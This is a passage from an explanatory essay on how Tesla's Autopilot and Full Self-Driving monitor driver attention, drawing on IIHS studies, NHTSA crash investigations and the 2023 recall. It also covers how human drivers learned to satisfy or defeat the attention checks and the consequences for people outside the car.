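IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab lent the car for a month to 14 people who had never used partial automation. They drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half of these cases, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but apparently wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. As with drug alerts, people got many warnings to do something they were arguably already doing.

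Drivers usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings (1.9%) escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them with the same driver, whom losing Autopilot for one trip apparently did little to deter.

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose 26% and the rate of escalations fell 64%, so a given reminder became about 70% less likely to escalate. A company that tracked only escalations could easily conclude that its drivers had become more attentive.

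However, the researchers observed that drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel during the reminders and in the ten seconds before and after them. Drivers also took their hands off again sooner after a reminder stopped. They had learned how much time they had and what input the sensor required, much as a nurse can pass a scanner check by using a duplicate wristband.

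This doesn't prove that the drivers became more dangerous. The researchers measured inattention around the reminders, so we don't know how it changed during the rest of the drive. The reminders may have kept lapses of attention short, and short lapses raise the risk of a crash less than long ones. But if a driver looks away often enough, brief moments of attention may be of little use. The study also had no group driving without reminders, so it can't show whether attention would have declined even more without them.

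A second IIHS study suggests that it might have, because drivers of a different car also became distracted. For four weeks, 29 people drove a 2017 Volvo S90 with a system called Pilot Assist. They were in three groups, each with a different version of the software. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. Two groups became distracted more often in the second half of the month. The third had updated attention reminders, but its members were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

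The researchers had also started recruiting only people who drove a lot on highways, so the third group's result does not show that the new reminders failed. Drivers also decide when to turn the system on, and if they do so mainly on easy stretches of road, they might have been somewhat more distracted there anyway. That seems unlikely to explain all of the difference. In an earlier study, IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers who had become used to Pilot Assist were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel while using it as when they drove manually.

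### What 956 crashes showed

In August 2021, the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating 11 incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. It eventually reviewed 956 reported crashes. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency set aside 489 of them, for example because another driver was at fault or the data were insufficient.

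Of the remaining 467 crashes, 145 involved a loss of grip on wet or slippery roads, and in 111 the driver had accidentally turned off Autosteer. In the other 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the results:

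| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

A car at 70 miles an hour covers about 510 feet in five seconds, so in more than half of these crashes the driver had a good chance to stop or steer away. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes with suitable records, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

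NHTSA also found that these drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks. This is the best evidence that drivers can pass the checks without watching the road, although the investigators mostly inferred inattention from late reactions.

The investigation can't show whether Autopilot is more dangerous per mile than ordinary driving. Tesla gets automatic reports mainly of crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Crash reports also leave out cases where a driver using Autopilot noticed a hazard in time.

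NHTSA compared Tesla's design with those of other manufacturers and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak attention checks with a system that did much of the driving itself. If a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, while the rival systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. Tesla's design may have discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" invited people to trust the car too much.

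### A recall without a visit to the garage

On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla conceded that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in some circumstances. But it did not accept NHTSA's analysis, and wrote that it was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation.

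Tesla sent the fix as a software update, which had reached 98.8% of the cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). A carmaker can change a safeguard in two million cars remotely and change it again later, as Tesla did, while a hospital has to improve its carts or labels ward by ward.

The table lists the five parts of the fix and the limitations described in NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

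| Change | Limitation |
|---|---|
| Drivers can turn Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk instead of two, which makes it clearer when it is off | Off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers can reverse it |
| Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway | – |
| Closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on | Tesla later changed its sensitivity and the period it samples |
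| One-week suspension after repeated forced shutdowns of Autopilot | – |
| Larger alerts, higher on the screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

The suspension is probably the most promising of these changes. Drivers who answer every reminder just in time never reach a lockout, so a penalty based only on lockouts would miss them. Tesla's version can also count frequent warnings against a driver. But if half the warnings go to people with a hand on the wheel, as in the IIHS study, counting them may penalize some attentive drivers.

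### Did the recall work?

NHTSA closed its investigation on April 25, 2024, and opened another the same day to find out whether the recall had worked. The agency had already identified 20 crashes in cars with the new software. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, accused Tesla of doing "the least possible remedy", according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*.

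The 20 crashes prove only that the update did not prevent every crash. They occurred over four and a half months, a rate of four or five a month. In the roughly 13 months from August 2022 to the end of August 2023, NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of the same three types, or about 17 a month. The later rate is much lower, but that count was preliminary and covered only cars that had received the update, which did not reach all cars at once. Without the number of miles driven, neither figure shows whether the risk changed.

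More worryingly, when NHTSA's own engineers tested the software with the cabin camera obscured, they found no difference between the old and new versions in when the warnings began. The tests did not cover every part of the fix, but they suggest that it added little when the car had to rely on the steering wheel sensor.

NHTSA did not say whether Tesla's later change to the monitoring made it stricter or more lenient. It asked Tesla to explain this and any other changes, and to supply weekly figures for miles driven, warnings and suspensions, with and without the update. Those figures could do much to show whether the recall worked. But Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire first response, so there is no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2024). Tesla's reasons for the change don't appear to be public either.

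Bishop (2023), in *NHTSA looking into Tesla’s possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*, reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had earlier agreed with a Twitter user who thought drivers with more than 10,000 miles on Full Self-Driving should no longer get reminders to hold the wheel. In the IIHS studies, experience mostly made drivers less attentive, so it seems a poor reason to stop checking them, even if experienced drivers may know better where the software fails.

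As of early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the inquiry, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

### Sleeping drivers and a misleading name

NHTSA has meanwhile turned its attention to Full Self-Driving. In October 2025 it began investigating reports that the software had broken traffic laws, and in March 2026 it escalated a separate investigation into how the software performs in poor visibility. Each covers about three million cars. Both mainly concern how the software drives and whether it warns the driver in time, rather than whether the driver is watching the road.

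In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked federal officials about the drivers, citing 43 videos collected by NBC News that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas. The videos can't show how common this is, and some of the drivers may have been pretending. Still, 17 of the videos were from 2026, when almost all the recalled cars had the update.

*Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes owners who post videos of themselves sleeping, playing games or watching television while the car drives. The Australian nurses, by contrast, lowered their voices when they talked about workarounds.

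Companies have also sold products made to fool the checks. In June 2018, NHTSA declared one of them unsafe and sent its seller a cease-and-desist letter. A driver who buys such a product faces no obstacle except the check itself, unlike a worker who bypasses a broken scanner to finish a job.

Drivers also get mixed messages about how closely they must watch the road. In September 2026, Elon Musk shared a video of a 98-year-old who admitted to not watching the road while using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Lambert, 2026, *Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice*). Two months later, he promoted the system as safer for older people, while Tesla's fine print still required the 93-year-old in its advertisement to watch the road (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*).

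Regulators have had some success in getting the product's name changed. Tesla changed the name from "Full Self-Driving" to "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026). The system is still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States.

### People outside the car

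When a nurse skips a scan, the patient bears most of the risk, while an inattentive driver endangers both themselves and people who never chose the product and may not know it is in use. In March 2023, a Tesla traveling at highway speed on Autopilot in North Carolina hit and seriously injured a child who was getting off a school bus. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the bus and the child in time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

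In June 2026, a Tesla using an automated driving feature crashed into a Texas home at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside, according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). The feature's use doesn't establish what caused the crash, and NHTSA opened a special investigation. Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that authorities charged the driver with manslaughter the following month.
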